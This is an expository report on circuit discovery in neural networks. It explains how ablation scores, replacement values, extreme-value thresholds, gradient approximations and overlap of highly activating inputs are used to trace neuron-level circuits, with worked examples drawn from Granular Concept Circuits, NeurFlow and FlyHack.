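# Circuit discovery in neural networks through ablation and overlap of highly activating inputs

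## Neurons, concepts and circuits

Circuit discovery is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers search a network for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that together carry out one piece of the computation, such as detecting a dog's head in a photograph. One group of methods builds circuits from individual neurons, using two measurements to decide which neurons belong together. Researchers switch off one neuron and record how far another's activation falls. They also collect the inputs that activate each neuron most and count how many the two neurons share. *Granular Concept Circuits*, by Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), and *NeurFlow*, by Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), both apply these measurements to image classifiers, which take in a picture and output a class such as "airliner" or "pomeranian".

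### Layers and neurons

An image classifier consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a kind of network in which a convolutional layer slides small learned filters over its input and replaces every negative result with zero. Some layers then shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each small region. The first layer of the paper's network has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. From an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each filter produces a grid of 55 by 55 numbers, which are high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. This grid is called a channel, or feature map. The last layers combine the channels into one score per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

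"Neuron" here means the smallest unit that a method tracks. In a convolutional network, that is a whole channel, with all 3,025 numbers in its grid. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input. When a method needs a single number for the whole image, researchers take the grid's average or maximum.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many newer image models, have no such channels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each block of the network has an attention step, which mixes information between patches, and a feed-forward step, which processes each patch separately. The feed-forward step expands each patch's list into a longer hidden list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the hidden list, and Kwon and colleagues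 read its activation at the first linear layer of the feed-forward step.

Circuit size depends heavily on where one reads the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits made of hidden entries were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of entries in the feed-forward output. They hypothesize that the nonlinear function encourages meaningful features to line up with single entries because it acts on each hidden entry separately.

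This report's running example is a simplified classifier that receives a photograph of a dog. The photograph is the query, the input whose processing the researcher wants to explain. Neurons in an early layer respond to edges and curves. In later layers, one neuron responds to the texture of fur, another to eyes and another to snouts. These feed a dog-head neuron, which raises the logit of the class "dog". The example is based on *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced dog-head neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 back to neurons for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

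### Concepts and top inputs

Concepts are properties that a person can recognise, such as fur, eyes and snouts. They include colours, textures, parts and whole objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tested how well neurons match concepts in VGG-16, a network trained to sort scenes into 365 categories. It compared each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer with 1,825 concepts. The channels matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway".

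The threshold for a match was low, however. A channel matched a concept if its most active regions and the regions showing the concept overlapped by at least 4 percent of their combined area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that, with an earlier version of the method, only a small fraction of channels reached 4 percent even in the most interpretable network.

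Researchers can also learn what a neuron responds to without labels, which takes less work. They run a probe set $D$, a large collection of inputs such as the ImageNet photographs, through the network and rank the inputs by the neuron's activation. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, the top inputs of neuron $i$ are the $k$ members of $D$ with the largest $a_i(x)$. For the dog-head neuron, we would expect these to be dog portraits. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) notes that the choice of probe set determines which concepts a method can extract.

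A neuron's top inputs also don't show how broad its concept is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat, so "pet" and "animal" both fit all its top inputs. Ruling out "animal" requires the other three images, which show animals but leave the neuron inactive.

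Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to more than one concept. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Bağcı and colleagues show a neuron in the last layer of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection amounts to 25 that can't be considered separately.

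### Why one measurement is not enough

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero, and recomputing everything downstream. In the example, setting the fur neuron's whole grid to zero and running the photograph through the network again might lower the dog-head neuron's activation from 8 to 5. That drop would show that the dog-head neuron depends on the fur neuron, at least for this photograph.

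A circuit is a graph of such dependences. The nodes are neurons, and each edge runs from a source neuron in one layer to a target neuron in a later one. The graph is directed and acyclic because activations pass through the layers in one direction. Olah and colleagues assign each edge the network's learned weight, while Kwon and colleagues assign it the measured effect of ablation.

A large drop in activation shows that the target neuron depends on the source neuron, but not what information it receives from it. Switching off a neuron for blue sky, for example, might also lower the dog-head neuron's activation. Kwon and colleagues found strong dependences between neurons whose most activating inputs have nothing visible in common, which they attribute to the nonlinear operations between layers. An edge from "sky" to "dog head" would accurately record the ablation result but would be misleading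 as an explanation of how the network recognises dogs.

A small drop is ambiguous too, because several neurons may have the same effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57.

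Shared top inputs have the opposite weakness, because two neurons can have many in common even if neither affects the other. For example, photographs of leashes usually contain dogs, so a leash neuron and a dog-head neuron may share many top inputs. Olah and colleagues describe a closely related case, in which a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector are highly correlated but detect different things. A strong response also doesn't imply a strong influence on the network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a car photograph with a grey square and observed how the classifier's output changed. The channel with the strongest response in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

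Language models provide similar evidence. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of neurons and other internal features, some based on the texts that activate a feature most and some on the words it promotes. Descriptions based on top texts were generally better at capturing what activates a feature, while those based on promoted words were better at capturing its effect on the output. Combining the two usually worked best. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition and promoted the idea of war. Together, these facts show that it helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

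Requiring both dependence and shared top inputs rules out the sky neuron, and also the leash neuron if it has no influence on the dog-head neuron. What a neuron that passes both tests contributes must still be partly inferred. For example, a fur neuron could pass both even if the dog-head neuron depends only on the part of its signal that tracks the colour brown.

### From single neurons to traced circuits

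Researchers first applied these measurements to single neurons. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations of each channel and saw corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* to test whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than the rest, and found that they do not. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a channel's selectivity was negatively correlated (−0.428) with the damage caused by removing it. On this evidence, the neurons with the most consistent top inputs might be the wrong ones to study.

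Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides the effect. They removed a channel that responds to beds from a network that classifies places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. Bau and colleagues then combined concept matching with ablation. The four channels that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent (guessing gives 50 percent).

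*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* calls the losses in ablation experiments small, at around 8 percent per class on average, with 50 percent in one extreme case. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) identifies a more fundamental limit. Ablating a single neuron shows how a network trained with that neuron behaves without it, but not whether a network trained without such neurons would do worse.

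These studies linked neurons to concepts or to the final output, but not to each other. Olah and colleagues examined the connections between neurons by reading the learned weights of InceptionV1 directly, after what they describe as thousands of hours studying its neurons. Their dog-head circuit spans four layers and has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and the two then merge in neurons that respond to either direction. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) continued this series, in which circuits were traced by hand.

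Tracing circuits by hand does not scale to large networks, and researchers soon developed automated methods. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, which tests which connections can be removed without changing a chosen behaviour much. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), it recovered known transformer circuits. In 2024 Rajaram and colleagues extended automation to vision models with a method that builds one circuit from a few example images. More recent methods differ in which parts of the network they track. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) connects larger components of vision transformers, whereas Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for recurring groups of neurons.

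Kwon, Lee and Choi presented Granular Concept Circuits at the International Conference on Computer Vision on 21 October 2025, according to their university (KAIST, 2025). The method takes one image and traces several circuits forward through the network, each meant to capture one concept in the image. It accepts a connection only if both ablation and overlap in highly activating inputs support it.

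NeurFlow (Cao et al., ICLR 2025) explains a whole class by working backward from that class's output. For each neuron, it looks for the few neurons in the layer below whose removal would most change the set of inputs that activate it most strongly. It then groups neurons with similar concepts.

### The steps in order

Both procedures follow the same broad sequence.

1. Choose the units and the probe set. The units are channels or hidden entries in selected layers. Granular Concept Circuits ranks whole images, while NeurFlow ranks patches cut from images of one class at several sizes, since small patches isolate simple features and large ones capture complex features.

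2. Choose where to start. The starting point is the root neuron. For a single image it can be any neuron that the image excites unusually strongly compared with the rest of the probe set, and for a class it is the neuron that outputs the class's logit.

3. Score the connections between the current neuron and the neurons in the adjacent layer, by ablation or a cheaper estimate of its effect, and by how far top inputs overlap or change.

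4. Set thresholds. Nearly every neuron has some effect on the next layer, so the cut-off largely determines the size of the circuit. A loose one lets in incidental connections, and a strict one can split a single concept over several circuits.

5. Trace. Each neuron that passes becomes a new starting point, and the scoring repeats layer by layer until no connection passes or the layers run out.

6. Test the circuit against the model's output. A necessity test removes the circuit and measures how much the output suffers. A sufficiency test keeps only the circuit and measures how much of the output survives. The results can diverge: if other neurons duplicate the circuit's work, the circuit may be sufficient and its removal nearly harmless.

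## Measuring how one neuron depends on another by ablation

Kwon and colleagues use ablation to compute a Neuron Sensitivity Score for each connection. They run the next layer twice on the same image, once with the source neuron intact and once with it set to zero, and compare the results.

Let $a^l$ be the activations of layer $l$ on the query, and let $f^{l+1}$ be the computation that produces the next layer from them. Let $\hat{a}^l_c$ be the same activations with neuron $c$ set to zero. For each target neuron $i$ in the next layer, the raw score is the fall in its activation, with any rise counted as zero:

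$$\tilde{S}_i = \max\left(0,\; f^{l+1}_i(a^l) - f^{l+1}_i(\hat{a}^l_c)\right)$$

Dividing by the total over all targets gives the Neuron Sensitivity Score:

$$S_i = \frac{\tilde{S}_i}{\sum_j \tilde{S}_j}$$

Each score is the target's share of the total fall, so the scores from one source add up to 1. Ablating a source gives the scores for all its targets, so a layer of 512 channels needs 512 ablated runs and one intact run. In the classifier ResNet-50, a "layer" is one of 16 blocks, each with several convolutions, so the fall includes indirect effects that pass through other neurons inside the block.

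In the dog example, suppose the source is a curve neuron in an early layer and the next layer has four neurons:

| Target neuron | Source intact | Source at zero | Fall | Clipped fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.857 |
| Snout | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Fur | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clipped falls add up to 3.5, and the eye neuron's share is 3.0 / 3.5, or 0.857.

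The fur neuron's activation rises when the curve neuron is off, which means the curve neuron was inhibiting it. Clipping gives the fur neuron the same score as the sky neuron, whose activation didn't change. Kwon and colleagues clip scores because they want only positive relationships, but inhibition can be central to a circuit. A dog-head circuit built from Neuron Sensitivity Scores would omit the mutual inhibition between its left-facing and right-facing pathways.

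Dividing by the total fall hides how large the effect was. If the eye neuron had fallen by only 0.003 and the snout neuron by 0.0005, the scores would still be 0.857 and 0.143. This makes edges from different sources hard to compare, though it doesn't change the ranking of targets for a single source. A neuron that strongly drives 100 targets equally gives each a score of 0.01, while a neuron with one faint effect gives its only target a score of 1. Recording the total fall next to the scores would fix this without extra computation.

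### Neurons that matter only together

Kwon and colleagues ablate neurons one at a time because there are too many combinations to test. A set of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about $10^{154}$ for a layer of 512. They describe single ablation as a first-order approximation, which captures each neuron's separate effect and ignores interactions between neurons.

Ablating one source at a time can miss a target's dependence on redundant sources. Suppose the target's activation is $\max(a, b)$ and both sources, $a$ and $b$, are at 1. Setting $a$ to zero leaves $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so the activation does not fall, and the same is true of $b$. Both sources get a score of zero, although together they supply the whole activation.

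Now suppose the target computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When both sources are 1, the target is 1, and removing either source reduces it to zero. Each source appears responsible for the entire activation, so the two drops add up to 2, twice the target's original activation. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore double-counts neurons that only have an effect together, in addition to missing neurons that can replace each other.

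The first error occurs in real networks, for example with the six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for connections between larger components. Many connections can be removed individually because the computation can take another route, so an algorithm that prunes them one by one has to keep some and drop others that would have worked equally well.

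Testing pairs is a compromise, but a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reduces the work by choosing one component in advance. It then measures the effect of ablating each other component twice, once with the chosen component intact and once with it ablated. In the $\max(a, b)$ example, this identifies $b$ as a backup for $a$, because ablating $b$ has no effect while $a$ is intact but removes the whole activation once $a$ is ablated.

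Later components in language models often seem to compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair, but these components may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only lifts that opposition. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and varied how much they weakened the one or two neurons or other directions that carried most of the judgement. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the amount of signal removed, and 52 of those moved against the signal. If a component switched on only after a large loss of signal, its contribution would have stayed constant and then changed suddenly.

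If they are right, such components belong in the circuit, because they perform their function on every input. Self-repair should distort the Neuron Sensitivity Score less than it distorts measurements at the model's output, because the score measures the effect at the next layer, before later neurons can respond.

### What to put in the neuron's place

An ablated neuron still passes a number to the next layer. Kwon and colleagues use zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and is not guaranteed to be neutral. Researchers also use the neuron's mean activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input chosen at random (resampling). A counterfactual value is the neuron's activation on a matched input that differs only in the property of interest, such as the same photograph with a cat's head in place of the dog's.

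Zero and mean ablation can give different scores to the same source neuron. Suppose a target receives $w$ times the source's activation $a$, and stays above zero throughout. Setting the source to zero lowers the target by $wa$, while setting it to its mean $\bar{a}$ lowers the target by $w(a - \bar{a})$. A source with the same activation on every image carries no information about the image, yet zero ablation can give it a high score, while mean ablation gives it a score of zero. However, mean ablation also gives a score of zero to any neuron whose activation on the query equals its mean, even if the target depends on it.

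Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results when a neuron's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the neurons most involved in grammatical agreement in seven language models and compared how much accuracy dropped under each method. In the five models with mean activations near zero, the correlation between the two sets of accuracy drops was at least 0.988. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many means are far from zero. Image classifiers with ReLU channels probably resemble GPT-2 in this respect, because their activations are never negative and a channel's mean can be near zero only if the channel is almost always inactive.

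Ahmad and colleagues place all these methods on one scale, which they call the dose. Take a pair of contrasting inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and let $m$ be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ their difference. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its own activation, −1 if it takes its activation on the contrasting input, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a dog and 2 on a cat. Then the midpoint is $m = 3$ and the difference is $\Delta = -2$, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3. This pushes the neuron well past its value for a cat, rather than only removing the evidence for "dog" over "cat". Setting a neuron to zero gives a dose of 0 only if the two activations are equal in size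 and opposite in sign, such as 1 and −1.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model's output least. Replacing the neuron's value with zero, the mean or a resampled value also removes its information about the current input, so any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must be spoofing.

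They tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, who must be John. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1 percent of the damage that zero caused, 33.0 percent of the damage that the mean caused, and 17.7 percent of the damage that resampling caused. On this evidence, most of what zero ablation measured was spoofing. But finding the best constant takes a lot of computation, because each component needs a separate optimisation.

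Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another real input can push the network outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' activations on images of one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Relative to the centre, one image lies at the right-hand edge, at $(r, 0)$, and another lies at the top, at $(0, r)$. Copying the first neuron's value from the first image into the second produces $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41 percent farther out than any real image. The same problem arises for nearly every shape except a rectangle aligned with the axes, which would require the neurons to vary independently.

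Grant and colleagues add that activations outside the normal range are not always harmful. If the next layer's weights cancel the abnormal part, that layer's output is unaffected. But the abnormal state may activate a pathway that natural inputs never use, so that the experiment appears to confirm a circuit the network doesn't normally rely on.

The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons specialised for particular domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using zero, mean and counterfactual values. With all three, ablating a domain's own neurons hurt performance in that domain more than ablating another domain's neurons did. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with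 zeros, but in only 3 percent with resampled values. Using zeros also removes the components that reduce support for the prediction, which can make a circuit look more capable than it is.

### FlyHack: a test of every connection

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested replacement values on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that is small enough to ablate exhaustively. Flyvis has 64 cell types with wiring based on the fly's anatomy, and its makers trained it to estimate motion in video. Each of its 604 connections links one cell type to another, which is coarser than a link between single neurons. Dhawan ablated every connection in ten trained copies of the network and measured two responses to moving stripes in each, giving 20 cases.

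The experiment replaced a connection's signal with zero, its average over the same video, its average over other videos, or its frame-by-frame signal from a contrasting video. The average over the same video leaked information. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that reproduced the network's output on at least six of eight test clips when everything outside the set was ablated. With same-video averages, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, and the median set had 4.5 connections.

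In 13 of those 16 cases, however, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so it could not have processed the video. The information about motion came from the averages inserted into the ablated connections, which differed from clip to clip. Dhawan's remedy is to take the averages from other videos. Li and Janson note that counterfactual values carry a similar risk because a matched input shares many features with the original.

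With zeros, by contrast, no search succeeded in any of the ten copies, even with 60 connections. A looser criterion, which required only that the output on one stimulus stay above 80 percent of normal, accepted sets of two to eight connections. But passing that criterion meant little, because when Dhawan removed most of the network, the output ranged from below zero to more than 1,000 times its normal value.

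The choice of replacement also changed which connections looked important. Same-video and other-video averages agreed on about 16 of the top 20 connections, but on average only five to seven were in the top 20 under all three of zero, mean and counterfactual replacement. A circuit drawn from one top-20 list would therefore consist mostly of connections whose place on the list depends on the method. The proportions may differ in an image classifier, since flyvis has feedback loops that can amplify a disturbance.

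FlyHack also provides evidence on the two shortcuts in the Neuron Sensitivity Score. Between 43 and 46 percent of the top 20 connections were inhibitory, compared with 38 percent of all connections, so ignoring inhibition would miss many of the top connections in this network. Ablating connections one at a time also predicted their joint effect poorly. Dhawan ranked connections by their measured individual effects, kept only the highest and set the rest to zero. Reproducing the output took a median of 320 of the 604 connections.

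### Choosing the strong connections

Once every target has a score, the researcher must decide which scores are high enough to count as connections. Most scores are small and a few are large. Kwon and colleagues set the cut-off with peaks-over-threshold, a statistical method used for rare events such as floods. It models only the upper tail of the scores, so it does not need to assume a shape for the whole distribution.

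Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, set out the steps. First choose a high initial threshold $t$, and for each score $X$ above it record the excess, $X - t$. Under weak conditions, the excesses above a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X - t > y \mid X > t) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\gamma y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

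Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\gamma$ the shape of the tail. A positive $\gamma$ means a heavy tail, in which very large scores are relatively common. A negative $\gamma$ means that scores have an upper limit, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential. The researcher fits both numbers to the observed excesses and chooses $q$, the proportion of scores that should exceed the final cut-off. With $n$ scores in total and $N_t$ of them above $t$, the cut-off is

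$$z_q \approx t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left(\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right)$$

For example, suppose a source has 2,000 targets, 100 of which score above $t = 0.002$, and the fit gives $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. For $q = 0.01$, the cut-off is about 0.0039, and we expect around 20 targets to pass.

Kwon and colleagues adopted the method to avoid tuning thresholds by hand, but the researcher still has to make some choices. They recommend an initial threshold between the 90th and 95th percentiles, since they found that looser values changed the results little, and they give no value for $q$. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile. Katz explains in *Peaks Over Threshold Approach Under Nonstationarity* that the Pareto formula fits better above a higher threshold, that a lower one leaves more data for a reliable estimate, and that there is no automatic procedure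 for choosing between them.

The fit is harder in small layers. Siffer and colleagues generally start from about 1,000 observations and warn that too few peaks can make the fit fail. In a layer with 64 channels, only three scores lie above the 95th percentile, hardly enough to estimate two parameters. Their method also assumes independent observations, but Neuron Sensitivity Scores from one source are dependent because they must add up to 1. It is therefore safer to treat $q$ as a setting for how strict the selection is than as an exact error rate.

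Kwon and colleagues mention a simpler alternative based on the interquartile range, the distance between the lower quartile $Q_1$ and the upper quartile $Q_3$. A score counts as unusually high if it exceeds

$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

In an example from the US standards institute NIST, the upper quartile is 742.25 and the interquartile range is 312.5, so the cut-off is 1,211. Only one of the 90 data points exceeds it, with a value of 1,441. This rule needs no fitting and works with fewer scores, but the share of scores it selects depends on the shape of their distribution. It would select about 0.35 percent of scores from a normal distribution and nearly 5 percent from an exponential one. Ablation produces skewed scores, which are closer to the exponential case.

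### Gradients as a cheaper estimate

A gradient measures how fast a target's activation changes when a source changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the source's activation estimates how much zero ablation would lower the target's activation. For mean ablation, the multiplier is the source's activation minus its mean. One backward pass from a target gives the estimates for all its sources, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each source. Using gradients therefore reduces computation most when there are many sources and few targets, as when tracing back from a single class logit.

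The gradient estimate is exact as long as the target changes linearly with the source between the source's actual activation and its replacement. For example, if the target is $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and both sources are 2, the target is 3. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the target to 1, a drop of 2, and the gradient estimate is also 2.

Gradient-based attribution fails when the target responds nonlinearly. For $\max(a, b)$ with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, it attributes the whole 1.1 to $a$, although removing $a$ lowers the target by only 0.1 because $b$ becomes the maximum. It can also miss inhibition entirely. A target that computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - a)$ outputs 0 at $a = 2$ and has a gradient of zero, but its output rises to 1 when $a$ is removed. This is why Li and Janson call gradients local and prefer ablation in highly nonlinear models.

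In FlyHack, Dhawan compared gradient estimates with the measured effect of ablating each connection in one network, using averages from other videos as the replacement. The average rank correlation was 0.872 when the estimates assumed the same replacement, but only 0.126 when they assumed zeros. A gradient score can therefore approximate one ablation experiment well and be nearly useless as a measure of effect size in another.

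Integrated gradients, which NeurFlow also uses, averages the gradient along a path from the replacement activation to the actual one. It should handle nonlinearity better than the one-step estimate, but in flyvis it did worse, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two responses. This may be partly because Dhawan's path changed all 604 connections together, while the ablations changed one at a time.

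Gradients were better at finding important connections than at measuring them. Even in the best case, the gradient estimate's top 20 included only about 13 of the true top 20 connections. But when the estimate and the ablation used the same replacement, the one-step estimate's top 40 contained 82 percent of the true top 20, and the top 40 from integrated gradients contained 68 percent. A researcher could use the one-step estimate to shortlist connections and then ablate only those, but would miss roughly one strong connection in five.

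## Measuring whether two neurons respond to the same inputs

Ablation can connect two neurons that have nothing recognisable in common, such as the sky neuron and the dog-head neuron. Kwon and colleagues filter out such connections with a Semantic Flow Score, which compares the two neurons' top inputs. Let $T_c$ be the top $k$ inputs of the source neuron $c$, and $T_i$ those of the target neuron $i$. The score is the fraction of the source's top inputs that are also top inputs of the target:

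$$s = \frac{|T_c \cap T_i|}{|T_c|}$$

In the dog example, suppose the source is the fur neuron and $k$ is 50:

| Target neuron | Images shared with fur neuron | Semantic Flow Score | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head | 20 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| Cat head | 10 | 0.20 | 0.111 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of images two sets share divided by the number of distinct images in the two sets combined. If each set has $k$ images and a fraction $s$ of them are shared, the sets share $sk$ images and contain $2k - sk$ distinct ones, so the Jaccard index is $s/(2-s)$. This increases with $s$, so the Jaccard index and $s$ always rank targets in the same order.

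With equal $k$, swapping source and target also leaves the score unchanged, so the direction of an edge comes entirely from the order of the layers and from the ablation.

Unlike the Neuron Sensitivity Score, the Semantic Flow Score does not depend on the query, so a researcher can rank the probe set once and reuse the result for every photograph. But the score describes what two neurons have in common across the probe set, which may differ from what connects them on the query photograph.

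### How much overlap to expect by chance

The ImageNet validation set has $N = 50{,}000$ images. If two neurons rank them independently, each of the target's top $k = 50$ images has a probability of 50/50,000 of being in the source's top 50. The two top-50 sets then share $k^2/N = 0.05$ images on average, which gives an average score of $k/N = 0.001$. A single shared image gives a score of 0.02, 20 times the chance level.

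A single shared image is not strong evidence when there are many targets, because some will share an image with the source by chance. Two unrelated neurons share at least one image about 4.9 percent of the time, so in a layer of 512 neurons, a source would share an image with about 25 unrelated targets. It would share two or more images with 0.6 targets on average, and three or more with about 0.01.

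The rankings of even unrelated neurons are probably not independent, since a cluttered or high-contrast photograph may excite many neurons at once. If so, the overlap expected by chance is higher than it would be under independence. One way to check is to count how many neurons in the layer have each image among their top inputs. Images that are top inputs for many neurons can then be given less weight.

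### The recommended threshold

Kwon and colleagues keep a target if its score is above the average across the target layer. They chose a lenient threshold because complex models contain many polysemantic neurons, and a strict one could remove valid connections. The average also adapts to each layer without manual tuning.

A target passes if it shares more images with the source than the average target does, so one shared image is enough whenever the average is below one. Suppose that, of 512 targets, 480 share no images with the source, 20 share one image and 12 share 20 images. The average is 260/512, or about 0.51 images, which corresponds to a score of 0.010. All 32 targets with any overlap pass, including the 20 that share only one image.

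If no target shares an image with the source, the average and the threshold are both zero. Every target then fails under the rule in Kwon and colleagues' text, which requires a score above the threshold, but passes under their pseudocode, which also accepts a score equal to it.

The average can also be too strict a threshold. If every target shares between 18 and 22 images with the source, roughly half fall below the average, even though all of them share far more images than expected by chance.

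The ablation test limits accidental connections. If 5 percent of 512 targets pass it, or about 26, only about one of those would also share an image with the source by coincidence. But the tracing repeats this step for every neuron it adds, so the errors accumulate. Requiring at least three shared images, as well as an above-average score, would remove nearly all of these coincidences. A polysemantic neuron that shares a third of its top inputs with the source would still pass.

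### Choosing the top inputs

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the value of $k$ that Kwon and colleagues used for the score, so anyone reproducing their circuits has to take it from their published code. They say that the four pictures shown for each neuron come from its top 10 validation images, but those pictures only illustrate the circuits. A score can't be interpreted without $k$, because one shared image gives a score of 0.1 at $k = 10$ but 0.005 at $k = 200$.

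*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups neurons in InceptionV1 that detect the same concept. The researchers used $k = 200$ with 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, choosing the largest $k$ that gave good groups in a reasonable time. They note that with a $k$ of a million, most neurons would have nearly the same top images. At that $k$, even unrelated neurons would score $k/N = 0.83$ by chance.

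A suitable $k$ also depends on how common the concept is in the probe set. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class. If a neuron responds to only one breed of dog, at least 150 of its top 200 images must come from other classes, where that breed appears only incidentally, if at all.

Very small sets are also unreliable, because they depend on a few extreme images. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) examined the logit for "Siberian husky" in the classifier ResNet-18. The image that activated it most belonged to the class "dogsled" and showed several dogs at once. To avoid relying on such extremes, they divided the validation set into 100 blocks of 500 images and took the top image from each block.

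For a convolutional network, the ranking also depends on whether the researcher takes the maximum or the average of each channel's grid. Park and colleagues use the maximum. Suppose a grid has 16 cells, and one image produces a single 8 with zeros elsewhere, while another produces a 2 in every cell. The first image ranks higher by maximum (8 to 2), but the second ranks higher by average (2 to 0.5). The maximum therefore suits a neuron that responds to small objects such as eyes, while the average suits one that responds to extended textures such as fur. Switching between the two can change which inputs rank highest, and therefore which circuit the researcher finds.

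The last choice is whether to rank whole images or parts of them. Kwon and colleagues rank whole images, so an image counts as shared even if the two neurons respond to opposite corners of it. They crop images to the region that excites a neuron only for display. Bağcı and colleagues instead rank single grid locations, or single patches in a transformer, so one image can contribute several entries to a neuron's top inputs.

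### Neurons that respond to different parts of an image

Neurons that detect different things, such as cars and roads or leashes and dog heads, may share many of the images that activate them most. Park and colleagues dealt with this problem by grouping neurons in two stages.

The method first looks for neurons in the same layer that have a high Jaccard index between their sets of top images, the 200 images that activate each neuron most. To avoid comparing every pair, it uses hashing to put neurons with similar sets in the same group with high probability. With the settings used, two neurons that share 10 of their 200 top images have about a 3 percent chance of being grouped together. The chance is about 50 percent for 26 shared images and above 99 percent for 50.

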